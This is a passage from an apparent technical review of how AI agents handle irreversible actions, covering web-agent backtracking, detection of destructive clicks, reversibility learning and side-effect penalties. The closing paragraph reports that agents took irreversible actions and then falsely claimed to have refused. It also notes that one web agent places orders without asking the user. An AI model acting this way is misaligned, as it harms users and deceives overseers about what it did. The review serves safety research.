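With m = 0 and t = 1, an estimate of 3 with an error of s = 2 shrinks to 0.6, while an estimate of 1.5 with s = 0.5 shrinks only to 1.2 and becomes the better choice. If s is the same for all options, shrinking doesn't change their order, but it does change how they compare with doing nothing. When m and t are right, results no longer fall short of the agent's estimates on average. Ben-Haim points out that these numbers are hard to get. A log of past predictions and results could supply them for routine actions, but would be little help for a new kind of action. Shrinking also makes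 the agent underrate the rare option that is as good as it looks.

Another remedy is to measure again. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) studies automatic improvements to the software around an agent. It averages four test runs per candidate, which halves the random error, and then runs new tests on the winner. The new result excludes the luck that helped the winner get chosen. This method requires more runs and corrects only errors that vary from run to run. If a simulator always predicts overly passive opponents, running it again repeats the mistake.

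A third approach penalizes uncertainty. The agent ranks options by estimate − λ·u, where u measures the model's uncertainty and λ sets the size of the penalty. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested this on a language model that wrote up to 512 answers to each school mathematics problem, from which a learned scorer picked one. They trained a small network to reproduce the scorer's internal signals on typical answers, and used its error on a new answer as u. Without the penalty, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with 512 answers, while with the penalty it peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%.

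But the penalty has to be large enough. In a separate comparison on the same problems, accuracy with 512 answers was 72.5% with a small λ and 81.0% with one four times as large. On other reasoning tasks, the scorer was so misleading that accuracy with 512 answers was 1.7% without the penalty and 11.0% with it. Ignoring the scorer and picking the most typical answer gave 22.1%.

Penalties for unfamiliarity also discourage good options that happen to be unusual. In *SAFER*, a paper on self-driving cars, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that keeping a planner where its model is reliable gives up any improvement that lies beyond the training data. In Diplomacy, such a penalty would probably miss much of the problem, because a neighbor's next move can be uncertain even when the position looks like thousands in the training data.

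### Planning for several things that others might do

Ni and colleagues recommend that an agent consider a range of possible actions by others instead of one prediction. Suppose a neighboring army will leave with probability 0.6. An attack gains 1 if the army leaves and loses 2 if it stays. A planner that assumes the most likely case predicts a gain of 1. The weighted average of both cases is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so the agent should not attack.

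The computation needed for such averages grows quickly. If each of six opponents has only eight possible sets of orders, there are 8⁶, or 262,144, combinations for every candidate. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (2021) describes an agent that samples some of them instead. Sampling adds random error, and halving that error takes four times as many samples.

The samples also have to resemble what people do, because a plan tailored to one kind of opponent can fail badly against another. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) addresses this with a search that penalizes departures from a model of human play. The resulting Diplomacy program was stronger and predicted human moves better than programs using the same kind of search without the penalty.

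### Imagined games as training material

The language models were more useful for training an agent than for choosing its moves. Ni and colleagues trained new Qwen3-1.7B players to copy the agent's orders from successful games. Some of these games took place in the engine, and in the others a language model received only the agent's orders and generated everything else. Each player then faced DipNet opponents from the same 200 starting positions.

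| Training games | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 real | 47.5% |
| 1,000 imagined | 43.0% |
| 1,000 real and 1,000 imagined | 53.5% |
| 2,000 real | 54.0% |
| 2,000 imagined | 47.5% |
| 1,000 real, starting from a model trained to predict boards | 59.5% |

Adding 1,000 imagined games to 1,000 real ones helped about as much as adding 1,000 more real ones, although a one-point difference is only two games. The player in the last row started from the Qwen3-1.7B that had learned to predict boards by training on 320,000 examples. It did almost as well as DipNet itself, which succeeded 61.0% of the time.

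Imagined games can be useful for training even when their predictions are too optimistic. DipNet chose the agent's orders in both kinds of game, so the new player was always copying sensible orders. The imagined boards only had to be plausible positions to practice on. But when an agent chooses between two moves, it needs to predict which one will work against its actual opponents.

### Fixed opponents and no negotiation

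In all the tests with an agent, the opponents were copies of DipNet that always gave the same orders in the same position, so Ni and colleagues could give the language model the opponents' orders in advance. No real player could have this information. Human opponents also learn during a game, and might start to exploit an agent that keeps expecting them to be passive.

The agent couldn't negotiate either, although players normally spend much of a Diplomacy game making and breaking promises. In a separate prediction test on games with messages, Ni and colleagues gave the models the messages that the agent had sent or received. A Qwen3-1.7B fine-tuned on such games predicted 18.2% of boards correctly with the messages and 18.3% without them. GPT-6-Sol improved from 8.9% to 11.1% with the messages, but it reached 10.2% even when the message text was blank.

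## Searching on live websites, where going back is not guaranteed

A web agent that predicts the results of its clicks, as WebDreamer does, can be wrong about what the next page will show. An agent can instead click, read the page that loads, and go back if it doesn't help. It then sees real results, but the search works only if it can return to where it was. A browser's back button returns to an earlier page but doesn't undo a comment, an order or anything else that the click sent to the website.

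### Tree search by clicking

Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) were the first to show, in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, that this kind of search helps on realistic web tasks. They tested it on all 812 tasks of WebArena, the set of copied websites on which Chae and colleagues also tested their simulators. They also tested it on VisualWebArena, an extension whose 910 tasks require the agent to understand images.

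The method is best-first search, which always continues from the most promising page found so far. GPT-4o writes 20 suggestions for the next action, and the search keeps the five most frequent. Each goes on a waiting list, along with the actions that lead to it from the starting page. The search takes the entry with the highest score, performs its actions and has GPT-4o rate screenshots of the resulting page 20 times, on the same 0-to-1 scale as in WebDreamer. The average is the page's score. If the score is high enough, the search ends. If not, GPT-4o suggests actions from the new page, and these start out with that page's score. After 20 pages, the agent goes to the best one it has seen.

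On VisualWebArena, GPT-4o solved 18.9% of the tasks without search and 26.4% with it. On WebArena, its success rate rose from 15.0% to 19.2%. These are early results from a 2024 model limited to five actions per task. More search clearly helped. On a sample of 200 VisualWebArena tasks, the success rate was 24.5% without search, 32.0% with 5 pages per search and 37.0% with 20. It reached 43.5% when the benchmark's own success check replaced GPT-4o's ratings, so better ratings would have helped. Most tasks still failed, even with a perfect check for success.

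Search can require up to 20 times as many calls to the language model, and going back adds delay. To go back, the agent returns to the starting page and repeats the stored actions, because the back button can lose the scroll position and any typed text. Suppose it takes three actions to reach a page, and five other pages are each one action beyond it. Visiting all five this way takes 20 actions, while an agent that could jump back to the shared page would need only 8.

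This worked because the websites were private copies. If an abandoned branch of the search posted a comment or placed an order, no real person received it, and whoever runs such a copy can restore its data. On a live website, the agent can return to the home page, but it can't reset the company's database. Replaying the steps along a path can add to the damage by repeating any lasting effects.

Koh and colleagues warn that a real deployment would have to keep destructive actions, such as placing an order, out of the search. They suggest training a classifier to recognize such actions, blocking certain pages by hand, or simulating the risky steps with a world model.

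*Agent Q* (2024) reports experiments on the live restaurant booking site OpenTable, where a trained agent succeeded in 81.7% of tasks without search and 95.4% with it. Success included clicking the button that completes the reservation, so each completed attempt books a real table unless something intercepts the click.

### How WebOperator goes back

Dihan, Hashem and colleagues (2025) built *WebOperator*, a search that doesn't assume every action is reversible. They call an action safe if it changes only temporary state, such as the scroll position or an open menu, and destructive if it changes persistent state, such as the website's database or the browser's cookies.

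WebOperator scores actions before performing them. A language model first writes a checklist of subgoals for the task, then estimates how far each suggested action would advance them. The agent therefore performs only the actions it has selected, whereas Koh and colleagues' agent must visit a page to rate it.

To return to an earlier page, the agent looks for the nearest checkpoint, meaning a page that stays the same when refreshed and has a different address from the page before it. The agent opens that address in a parallel browser tab and repeats only the few steps that came after it, such as scrolling or filling in a field. At each step, it compares the page with a description stored on the first visit. The element that the next action uses must still exist, with the same label and state, and the elements around it must match too. If everything matches, the new tab replaces the old one.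 Otherwise, the agent closes the new tab and continues from where it was.

WebOperator normally tries safe actions before destructive ones. It considers destructive actions when more than four actions are waiting, when at least two of those are destructive, or when nothing safe is left. After a destructive action, it discards every earlier page and starts a new search tree from the current one, because the stored pages may no longer match the website.

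### What each part contributed

WebOperator solved 54.6% of the WebArena tasks with GPT-4o and at most 20 steps per task. Koh and colleagues' search had solved 19.2%, and the best of the other tree searches in the comparison had solved 37.2%. In about 40% of the successful attempts, the agent went back at least once.

Better search accounts for only part of the improvement over Koh and colleagues. Dihan and colleagues also gave the agent examples from recorded sessions on the same websites and improved how it generates actions. The following table shows the results on a 155-task version of WebArena as they added the parts one at a time.

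| Version of the agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| One suggested action at a time, no search | 74 |
| Plus checks that the action is possible on the page | 83 |
| Plus several varied suggestions, with duplicates merged | 85 |
| Plus ordinary tree search | 80 |
| Plus checkpoints and separate treatment of destructive actions | 80 |
| Plus rules for which action to try next | 91 |
| Plus testing the return in a parallel tab | 93 |

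Ordinary tree search made the agent slightly worse, and the largest gain within the search came from the rules for choosing the next action. Those rules depend on treating destructive actions separately, which didn't by itself change the total number of tasks solved. In the step that added this treatment and checkpoints, the agent solved four more forum tasks and four fewer map tasks. The map site is read-only, so the handling of destructive actions can't explain the loss there. Differences of a few tasks may be due to chance.

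Dihan and colleagues also tested agents on 129 tasks on real websites. WebOperator solved 82, and AgentOccam, which doesn't use tree search, solved 63. Most of the tasks involved looking something up on sites such as Wolfram Alpha and arXiv, so they were a reasonable test of navigation but barely tested what happens when an action can't be undone.

### Buying a jacket

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the cheapest rain jacket in size M. The agent searches the shop, filters the results, puts a jacket in the basket, goes to the checkout and places the order.

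| Step | What changes | How to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Search for "rain jacket" | The page and its address | Open the earlier address |
| Select size M | The list of products, and on some sites the address | Open the address of the results and repeat any other filters |
| Click "Add to basket" | The basket, which the shop stores | Remove the jacket from the basket |
| Click "Checkout" | Usually just the page | Open the basket's address, though this may lose typed details |
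| Click "Place order" | The payment, the order, the stock and a confirmation email | No way back in the browser; the user may be able to cancel or return the jacket |

The first two steps are easy to undo. WebOperator would flag the search as possibly hard to undo if the agent pressed Enter, because Enter often submits a form, but not if the agent clicked a button labeled "Search".

At the third step, going back to an earlier page no longer undoes the action. An agent that searches by reset and replay might add jackets A, B and C in turn, returning to the home page each time, and then repeat the path to A because it was the cheapest. The basket would then contain two of A and one each of B and C, and an agent that doesn't check the basket would order all four. WebOperator would probably avoid this, since it would classify "Add to basket" as destructive and discard the earlier pages. That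 is stricter than necessary, because the agent can remove the jacket. But WebOperator would have to plan the removal as a new action, as its backtracking only revisits pages.

The search has to stop before the last step, placing the order. The agent can compare jackets, delivery costs and even order summaries, but it can't click "Place order" to test whether ordering is a good choice, because a refund would compensate for the order without undoing it.

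WebOperator's rules only delay such a click. If no safe actions remain, the agent performs the destructive action with the highest score, without asking the user. The rules keep the search from relying on outdated pages, but preventing an unwanted order would take a separate rule, such as requiring the user's approval before any payment.

### Recognizing a destructive button

Before a click, WebOperator's rules treat links as safe and buttons as potentially destructive, unless the button is disabled, opens a menu or has a label such as "back", "search" or "refresh". After the click, WebOperator checks what the browser sent to the website. By convention, a GET request only fetches information, while POST, PUT, PATCH and DELETE requests usually change something. This second check confirmed only about 37% of the actions that the rules had marked as potentially destructive.

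These false alarms matter little, because the agent only postpones a harmless click, but missing a destructive action is worse. Dihan and colleagues count logging out as destructive, but on many sites "Log out" is a link, so the first rule misses it. Some sites also log users out in response to a GET request, which the second test misses too. The published procedure also treats every action as safe if the user isn't logged in, although many shops let guests place orders.

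If the second test catches a missed action, WebOperator discards the outdated pages, but the order or deletion has already happened. If both tests miss the action, the agent may later repeat it while returning to an earlier page. The parallel tab stops the agent from continuing on a page that has visibly changed, and Dihan and colleagues describe it as a reliable backup when their rules fail. However, both tabs connect to the same website, so a purchase made in the parallel tab still goes through.

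A language model could instead judge how risky each action is. For *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025), trained annotators labeled the risk of 4,939 actions on 193 real websites. Adding an item to a cart counts as low risk because the user can reverse it, while sending an email or deleting an account counts as high risk. Without training for this task, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3 recognized only 24% to 59% of the high-risk actions, depending on the model and the test. GPT-4o-mini recognized 79.5% in one test but correctly labeled only 22% of the low-risk actions in that test.

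Zheng and colleagues trained a small model to detect high-risk actions, and it caught 83% to 90% of them in three of the four tests. The fourth test used social and entertainment sites, which had been left out of the model's training, and there it caught 67%. At that rate, an agent working on a kind of site the model wasn't trained on would get no warning for about a third of its high-risk actions.

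A button's wording is also a poor guide to its risk. Models often rated "Checkout" as high risk, although it usually opens another form, and they did the same with intermediate steps of an unsubmitted passport application. People can't always tell either. Zheng and colleagues let annotators perform an action when they couldn't otherwise determine its risk, and change the label after seeing the result.

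### What a page doesn't show

A website's state can change while a page stays the same. For example, an order may reduce the stock, notify a seller or start a delivery without changing the product page. WebOperator compares only the element it is about to use and its surroundings. This is reasonable when advertisements on the page change, but it can miss a change to the basket counter in the page's header.

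*SynWeaver* (2026), which generates training tasks for web agents, describes a broader comparison that can also miss real differences between pages. It first checks whether two pages have the same address, then compares their text descriptions after deleting all digits. If the descriptions don't match well enough, it can also have a model compare screenshots. Deleting digits keeps a clock or a view counter from causing a mismatch, but it also makes "Basket (1)" match "Basket (4)".

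Opening an old address can also fail to restore the browser's state. In Chromium, Firefox and Safari, Waghmare and Sufi typed text into a test form, closed the tab and opened the address again. The full text came back only if the page itself had been saving every change. Reopening the closed tab through the browser recovered unsaved text from plain text boxes in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and all three lost the contents of a rich-text editor.

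*Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) describes saving the whole software container that the browser runs in. This preserves the browser's memory too, but it can't guarantee the same behavior when external services are involved.

### Letting the model decide when to go back

Best-first search may also go back too often. In *Enhancing Web Agents with Explicit Rollback Mechanisms*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) point out that a page on the way to the goal may get a low score because it shows no sign of success yet, so the search jumps elsewhere. In their system, WebRollback, a language model reviews each new page and decides whether to continue or go back. To go back, it can pick any earlier page from a list, and the browser opens that page's address.

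Zhang and colleagues tested WebRollback on two sets of tasks on live websites, averaging over three runs. With Llama 3.3 70B, an agent that never used this kind of rollback completed 20.9% of the tasks on Mind2Web-Live, best-first search completed 21.2% and WebRollback 24.1%. On WebVoyager, the figures were 38.1%, 39.8% and 44.3%. With Qwen2.5-72B, WebRollback again did best on both sets, while best-first search did slightly worse than not searching. Letting the model choose when to return also reduced the number of jumps, from 8.1 to 5.0 per task for Llama on Mind2Web-Live. The researchers acknowledge that opening an old address can't reverse a lasting change.

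*BacktrackAgent* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to phone apps. After each action, one component checks whether the screen changed, and a trained model judges whether the new screen helps with the task. If either check fails, the agent goes back and a third component suggests a different action. On the Mobile3M benchmark, the agent succeeded in 54.1% of tasks, compared with 46.5% for the best earlier agent. Wu and colleagues attribute 5.65 points to the backtracking.

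However, the benchmark consists of recorded screens, so going back means loading an earlier recording, which always works. One of the paper's examples is a ten-step coffee order. If an agent placed that order in a live app and judged each action by its result, it would notice a mistaken payment only after paying.

The agent in *BEAP-Agent* (2026) had to backtrack using ordinary actions. It tried to do so in 35.8% of desktop tasks and reached a valid earlier state in 65.5% of attempts, after 2.72 steps on average. That success rate would be just enough in the first section's disk-cleaning example, where acting without looking ahead and relying on undo was worthwhile if undo worked more than 56% of the time. But the calculation assumes that undo is equally likely to work for every mistake, and serious mistakes may well be harder to reverse than wrong clicks.

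Later web agents still mostly go back by reopening a page's address. *STRUCTUREDAGENT* (2026) describes a planner that reopens the stored address of an earlier step before trying an alternative, and *See and Remember* (2026) describes one that keeps a stack of addresses so that it can leave a section of a site and return. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works on agents' memory and state, and rollback of effects such as payments was even rarer.

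*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, which shows the user what the agent can and can't reverse. The user specifies what should change and what must stay the same, for example moving a meeting without touching a flight booking. A separate model checks both against new screenshots, so it can't detect changes that the screen doesn't show. TaskVM marks each action as reversible, compensable or irreversible, and before a rollback it lists the effects it can't offset automatically.

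In a study with 37 participants, people felt more in control of recovery and trusted the agent more with TaskVM than with a chat interface. Yang and colleagues kept the agent's results the same in both conditions, so the study did not test whether TaskVM undid more mistakes.

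## Learning which actions cannot be undone

WebOperator uses hand-written rules to recognize destructive clicks. Other researchers have tried to make agents learn from experience which actions they can't reverse. This approach is limited, because an agent that knows nothing about its environment can't always avoid dead ends, however carefully it explores.

### Two identical doors

Suppose an agent stands in front of two identical doors. In one world, the left door leads to the goal and the right door leads to a pit with no way out. In another world, the doors are swapped. Everything the agent has observed is the same in both worlds, so any fixed rule makes the same choice in both and leads into the pit in one of them. Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem. If the agent goes left with probability p, it falls with probability p in one world and 1 − p in the other, and one of these is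 at least one half. With ten such choices in a row, some arrangement of the doors leaves the agent at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of survival. The agent could avoid the pit by choosing neither door, but then it would never reach the goal.

In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an untried action might lead to high rewards forever or low rewards forever. The agent could miss the high rewards if it never tries the action, and could be stuck with the low ones if it does. Lookahead doesn't help, because a simulator can't predict an action's outcome without some information about it.

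The problem disappears if the agent can get out of every state. If it falls into the pit, it loses some time but can go back and try the other door. Most theoretical guarantees in reinforcement learning assume this, or assume that somebody regularly returns the agent to the start. Some theorists instead judge an agent only by how well it does from whatever state it has reached. Plaut and colleagues point out that, by this standard, an agent in Hell is doing perfectly, because no action there is better than any other.

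Prior knowledge also removes the problem. In *Improved Safe Real-time Heuristic Search*, Cserna, Gall and Ruml (2019) study a planner whose user supplies a test for safe states, meaning states from which the agent can probably still reach a goal. The planner tries to always keep a backup plan for reaching one.

An agent that doesn't know which actions cannot be undone can ask a mentor who does. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved that, in general, such an agent either asks constantly or almost certainly causes a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behavior follows a pattern the agent could learn in a harmless environment, the agent can ask less and less often and still stay safe. A 2025 paper extends this result to agents that also have to earn rewards. It assumes that what the agent learns in one state carries over to similar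 states, so the agent only has to ask in unfamiliar ones.

This guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. The agent's average shortfall per step, compared with the mentor, shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n + 2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Halving the shortfall takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about 4 million times as many with ten.

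### Learning from the order of events

Without a mentor, an agent can try to learn from records of what happened before. Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, define the degree of reversibility of an action a in a state s as

φ(s, a) = the highest probability, over all ways of acting afterwards, of returning to s

An action is reversible if φ is 1 and irreversible if φ is 0. Computing φ exactly would require searching for the best way back from every action, so Grinsztajn and colleagues use a substitute that is easier to learn, namely which of two states usually comes first.

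*Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) illustrates the difference between irreversible and reversible events with a glass and a rubber ball. When a glass falls off a table and shatters, the intact glass always comes before the pieces on the floor. A rubber ball bounces back up, so it can be at table height either before or after it is on the floor.

To train the classifier, a program takes two observations from the same recording, no more than a fixed number of steps apart, and shuffles them. A neural network then estimates the probability that one came before the other. The recording shows the correct order, so nobody has to label actions as reversible or irreversible, and the method doesn't need rewards. To judge an action, the network compares the observations from before and after it. If the estimated probability of this order is above a threshold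 set by the designer, which suggests that the reverse order never occurs, the program treats the action as irreversible.

Grinsztajn and colleagues proved that this estimate limits how likely the agent is to return to an earlier state. Let b be the probability, averaged over an action's possible results, that the state before the action comes later in a recording than the state after it. The probability that the agent gets back to the earlier state is at most 2b, so if b is 5%, the agent returns at most 10% of the time. The factor of two is needed because an agent that keeps going back and forth between two states produces both orders about equally often, so b is only about 50% even though the agent always returns.

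But this holds only for an agent that behaves as it did in the recordings. Another agent might find a way back that this one never tried. The paper gives a second bound for agents that act randomly, with some chance of choosing each action, but it is very weak for actions that take many steps to undo. In one of the paper's Sokoban levels, reversing a push against a wall takes at least 17 moves. For an agent that picks among four moves at random, the bound guarantees only that b is at least about 3 in 100 billion. So a skilled player might be able to undo the push even if b is low.

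### Discouraging or forbidding irreversible actions

An agent can use the classifier in two ways. In reversibility-aware exploration, the agent loses some reward for each action it takes that seems too hard to reverse, so it still takes one if the benefit is large enough. In reversibility-aware control, a filter rejects these actions before the agent performs them, and the agent chooses again until one passes. The filter runs before an action's result is known, so Grinsztajn and colleagues train a second network to predict the classifier's output from the current state and the action alone.

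Both methods were tested on Cartpole, in which an agent moves a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. With no reward except the penalty for irreversible actions, an agent learned to balance the pole for 200 steps, the maximum. In a version with a limit of 50,000 steps, an agent that chose its moves at random reached the limit when the filter used a suitable threshold. Two standard learning programs lasted at most 1,152 and 2,801 steps. The filter was trained only on recordings of random play, which lasted 20 steps on average.

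Cartpole suits this method unusually well. The further the pole leans, the harder it is to bring back, so avoiding irreversible moves is nearly the same as balancing the pole. In most other tasks, an agent that only avoided irreversible actions would get nothing done.

Sokoban is a harder test, because only about 1% of actions are irreversible, according to Ferret, and many others take a long detour to reverse. If a classifier caught 95% of the irreversible actions and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest, only about 16% of its warnings would be correct. Using it as a filter would block many useful moves, whereas a penalty would only discourage them. Grinsztajn and colleagues used the penalty, which made a standard learning agent get stuck less often and eventually solve virtually every level in a set of 1,000. Ferret estimates that about half of all Sokoban levels require at least one irreversible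 push, so the agent must have learned to make such pushes when it needed them.

### The classifier has to have seen it happen

Grinsztajn and colleagues also built a small world called Turf, in which the agent can reach its goal by a stone path or by walking across grass, which permanently damages it. An agent with the filter learned to reach the goal without stepping on the grass once, although it learned more slowly than one without it. But the filter was trained on recordings of an earlier agent that wandered at random and trampled the grass. This did no harm because the grass was simulated.

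The classifier learns from pairs of states that occur in the same recording. If nobody has ever performed an action, there are no such pairs for it, and the classifier's estimate depends on which familiar actions the new one resembles. If the recordings show an agent deleting files and then restoring them from the trash, the classifier would learn that deletion is reversible, and might predict the same with equal confidence for a command that bypasses the trash. The recordings serve as the agent's prior knowledge, and they help only if they cover actions of the same kind.

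Recordings can also make a reversible action look irreversible. If an agent always checks its email before its calendar, the classifier may label the move from email to calendar as irreversible. Grinsztajn and colleagues reduce this risk by recording agents that are still learning and act partly at random, so their habits vary. This is reasonable in a game, but an engineer would want to prevent random actions on a company's server.

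### Learning the way back

*Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trained an agent to get back to where it started, whereas the agent in *There Is No Turning Back* never has to show that it can reverse anything. The *Leave no Trace* agent has two policies, or rules for choosing actions. The forward policy tries to do the task, and the reset policy then tries to return to the start, so the agent can practice again without a person resetting everything.

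The reset policy also acts as a safety check. Before the forward policy performs an action, the reset policy estimates how well it could recover afterwards. If the reward for resetting is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this estimate is the probability of getting back. If the estimate is below a chosen minimum, the agent returns to the start instead of performing the action. As the reset policy improves, it can return from more states, so the forward policy can explore further.

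In a small grid world with traps, raising the minimum from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of manual resets by 78% without slowing the agent's learning. In a simulated task where a robot arm pushes a puck, the agent eventually did as well as one that received a manual reset after every attempt, with half as many resets. When a simulated robot had to learn to run on top of a cliff, the agent needed about a tenth as many manual resets and earned more reward, since it spent less time stuck at the bottom.

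The reset policy's estimates can be wrong in unfamiliar states, so Eysenbach and colleagues trained many copies of the network that makes these estimates and compared the results. With a single network, the agent failed to learn the puck task. They acknowledge that the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has been in it or a similar one. The method also treats all manual resets as equally bad, although replacing a broken wine glass costs more than picking up a block. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes a related system that trains a classifier to recognize states the agent can't get out of, so the agent can ask for help.

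### Counting the states that an action rules out

An agent that can return to its starting point may still have broken something on the way, if its reset check looks only at its own position. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure how much an action limits what the agent could do later. The agent's reward at each step becomes

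r − β·d

where r is the reward for the task, d measures the side effects and β determines how much they count. To calculate d, one compares the current state s with a baseline s′, such as the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing:

d = (1/N) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all N possible states x. In the simplest version, R(s; x) is the agent's best possible chance of ever getting from s to x. The penalty d, which the paper calls relative reachability, is then the average loss of access to other states.

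A room has three vases, each intact or broken. If we ignore the agent's position, there are 2³ = 8 possible states. While all three vases are intact, the agent can reach all eight states, since it can still break any of them. After it breaks one, only four states remain reachable, so d = 4/8 = 0.5. The table compares d with a simpler penalty, which is 1 if the agent can't return to the baseline and 0 if it can.

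| Vases broken | States still reachable | Simple penalty | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |

With the simple penalty, an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the others. Relative reachability penalizes every broken vase, but each one adds less than the one before. In a room with a hundred vases, breaking the first adds a penalty of 0.5, and breaking the other 99 adds slightly less than that in total. The formula counts lost states, which is not the same as measuring harm. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, perhaps based on human feedback.

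The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. In one of the test worlds used by Krakovna and colleagues, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt toward a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent loses points when the customer eats the sushi, so it takes the dish off the belt. If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent never done anything, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back to be smashed, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues avoid both problems by comparing each action with doing nothing for that one step and then following what happens next.

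With this baseline, relative reachability led to the desired behavior in the sushi and vase worlds and in a third world, where the agent had to avoid pushing a box into a corner. The simple penalty failed in the box world, whatever the baseline. But these were tiny grid worlds, in which a program could track the routes between all pairs of states and perfectly simulate the results of doing nothing. In real environments, doing nothing isn't always harmless. On a winding road, a car crashes if the driver does nothing, so a self-driving car would lose no points for spilling coffee that would have spilled in the crash anyway.

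### Giving the agent an undo while it learns

*Learning to Undo* (Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal, 2025) combines a learned estimate of reversibility with an actual undo. For each action in each state, the program records how often the agent returns to that state within a set number of steps, and it penalizes actions from which the agent seldom returns. If an action turns out much worse than expected, the program also puts the agent back in the previous state.

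The experiments used two small standard tasks. In CliffWalking, the agent crosses a 4-by-12 grid. It loses 1 point for each step and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. In Taxi, a driver picks up and delivers a passenger on a 5-by-5 grid and loses 10 points for trying to do either in the wrong place. The table gives averages per episode.

| Version | CliffWalking: points | CliffWalking: falls | Taxi: points | Taxi: illegal actions |
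|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | −399.8 | 2.2 | −1,652.9 | 110.2 |
| With the reversibility penalty only | −427.5 | 2.4 | −1,686.1 | 111.8 |
| With rollback only | −174.9 | 0.004 | −551.8 | 0.03 |
| Full method | −179.8 | 0.004 | −567.1 | 0.07 |

The full method cut falls and illegal actions by more than 99%, but all the benefit came from rollback. The penalty based on learned reversibility made results slightly worse, both on its own and when combined with rollback.

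The rollback also seems to have cancelled bad actions without teaching the agent to avoid them. In Taxi, the full method used 111.5 rollbacks per episode, almost exactly the number of illegal actions under ordinary learning. The published averages add up only if the agent lost no points for an undone action. In CliffWalking, the agent using the full method took 182.9 steps, 3.4 of which the program undid, and lost 179.8 points. Sorstkins and colleagues note that their method needs a safe way to restore the previous state. Their experiment assumes that the agent has one, which removes the problem of dead ends. It therefore shows how valuable a perfect, penalty-free undo is, but gives little evidence about whether an agent can learn which actions are reversible.

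### Useful actions that are final, and harmful ones that are not

The main objection to avoiding irreversible actions is that many of them are useful. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. In the disk-cleaning example from the first section, a filter that forbids every permanent deletion would prevent the disaster, but it would also block deletion in the nine cases out of ten that would have gone well.

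One reply is to penalize irreversible actions rather than forbid them. The reward for making an omelette can then outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, just as the reward for solving a Sokoban level outweighs the penalty for an irreversible push. But someone has to set the size of the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of the penalty's weight, β, between 0.1 and 300 in each test world and kept the one that did best on a hidden score reflecting what the designer wanted. On a real task, a designer who had such a score could train the agent on it instead.

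Reversible actions can also do harm. An agent that switches off a hospital's alarm system for an hour can switch it back on, but this doesn't help a patient who needed it during that hour. Waghmare and Sufi therefore treat reversibility separately from how severe an action's effects are and whether the agent has permission to take it. This seems right. Irreversibility is a good reason to check an action more carefully first, but whether an action is reversible doesn't settle whether the agent should take it.

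Waiting can also be irreversible. If an agent delays submitting an application until the deadline has passed, it permanently loses the chance to apply, and a filter that checks only actions would not flag the delay.

### Can language models tell what is irreversible?

Language models are trained on much text about deleted files and nonrefundable tickets, so they might have the prior knowledge that a new agent in Turf lacks. But in the WebGuard tests, general-purpose models often failed to recognize high-risk actions on websites. Few other studies directly test how well language models can tell whether an action is reversible.

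Waghmare and Sufi made a register of 536 tools that agents can use, such as commands for files, databases and payments, and used AI assistance to sort them into five classes of reversibility. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150, mostly by approving classes that an AI system proposed. Of the 148 tools that received a class in this review, 75 got the same class as before, 67 got a stricter one and 6 got a more lenient one. These counts don't measure accuracy, because neither set of labels is known to be correct and the sample deliberately included every tool from two of the middle classes. Some disagreements came from the definition of reversibility, such as whether to count the chance that an outsider had already seen the change. Others were mistakes. For example, the AI system rated a browser search tool as harmless because it overlooked an option for saving the results to a file.

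In *Seen Is Set in Stone*, Zhang (2026) tested whether models notice that reading can be an irreversible action. In 60 small text worlds, the agent can read records and then travel back in time once to change something. Whatever it has read stays true, so reading the wrong record makes the change it needs impossible. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-4o-mini read such a record in a quarter to three quarters of attempts, while DeepSeek Flash rarely did.

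The two Claude models and GPT-6 Luna evidently understood the rule. They played perfectly when reading had no such effect, and after reading the wrong record, they almost always gave up on the change or predicted that it would fail. Their mistakes came from applying the rule too late. A one-sentence reminder in the instructions prevented a third to a half of these mistakes, and repeating it at every record prevented most of them. No reminder helped GPT-4o-mini. Time travel is an artificial setting, and in most real tasks reading is harmless, so the models' habit of reading first is usually good. But the result suggests a warning works best right before the action it concerns.

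A model's own account of its actions is also an unreliable safeguard. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether agents know when not to act, found cases where an agent took an irreversible action and then claimed to have refused. Its graders therefore check the record of the agent's actions as well as the agent's final answer.

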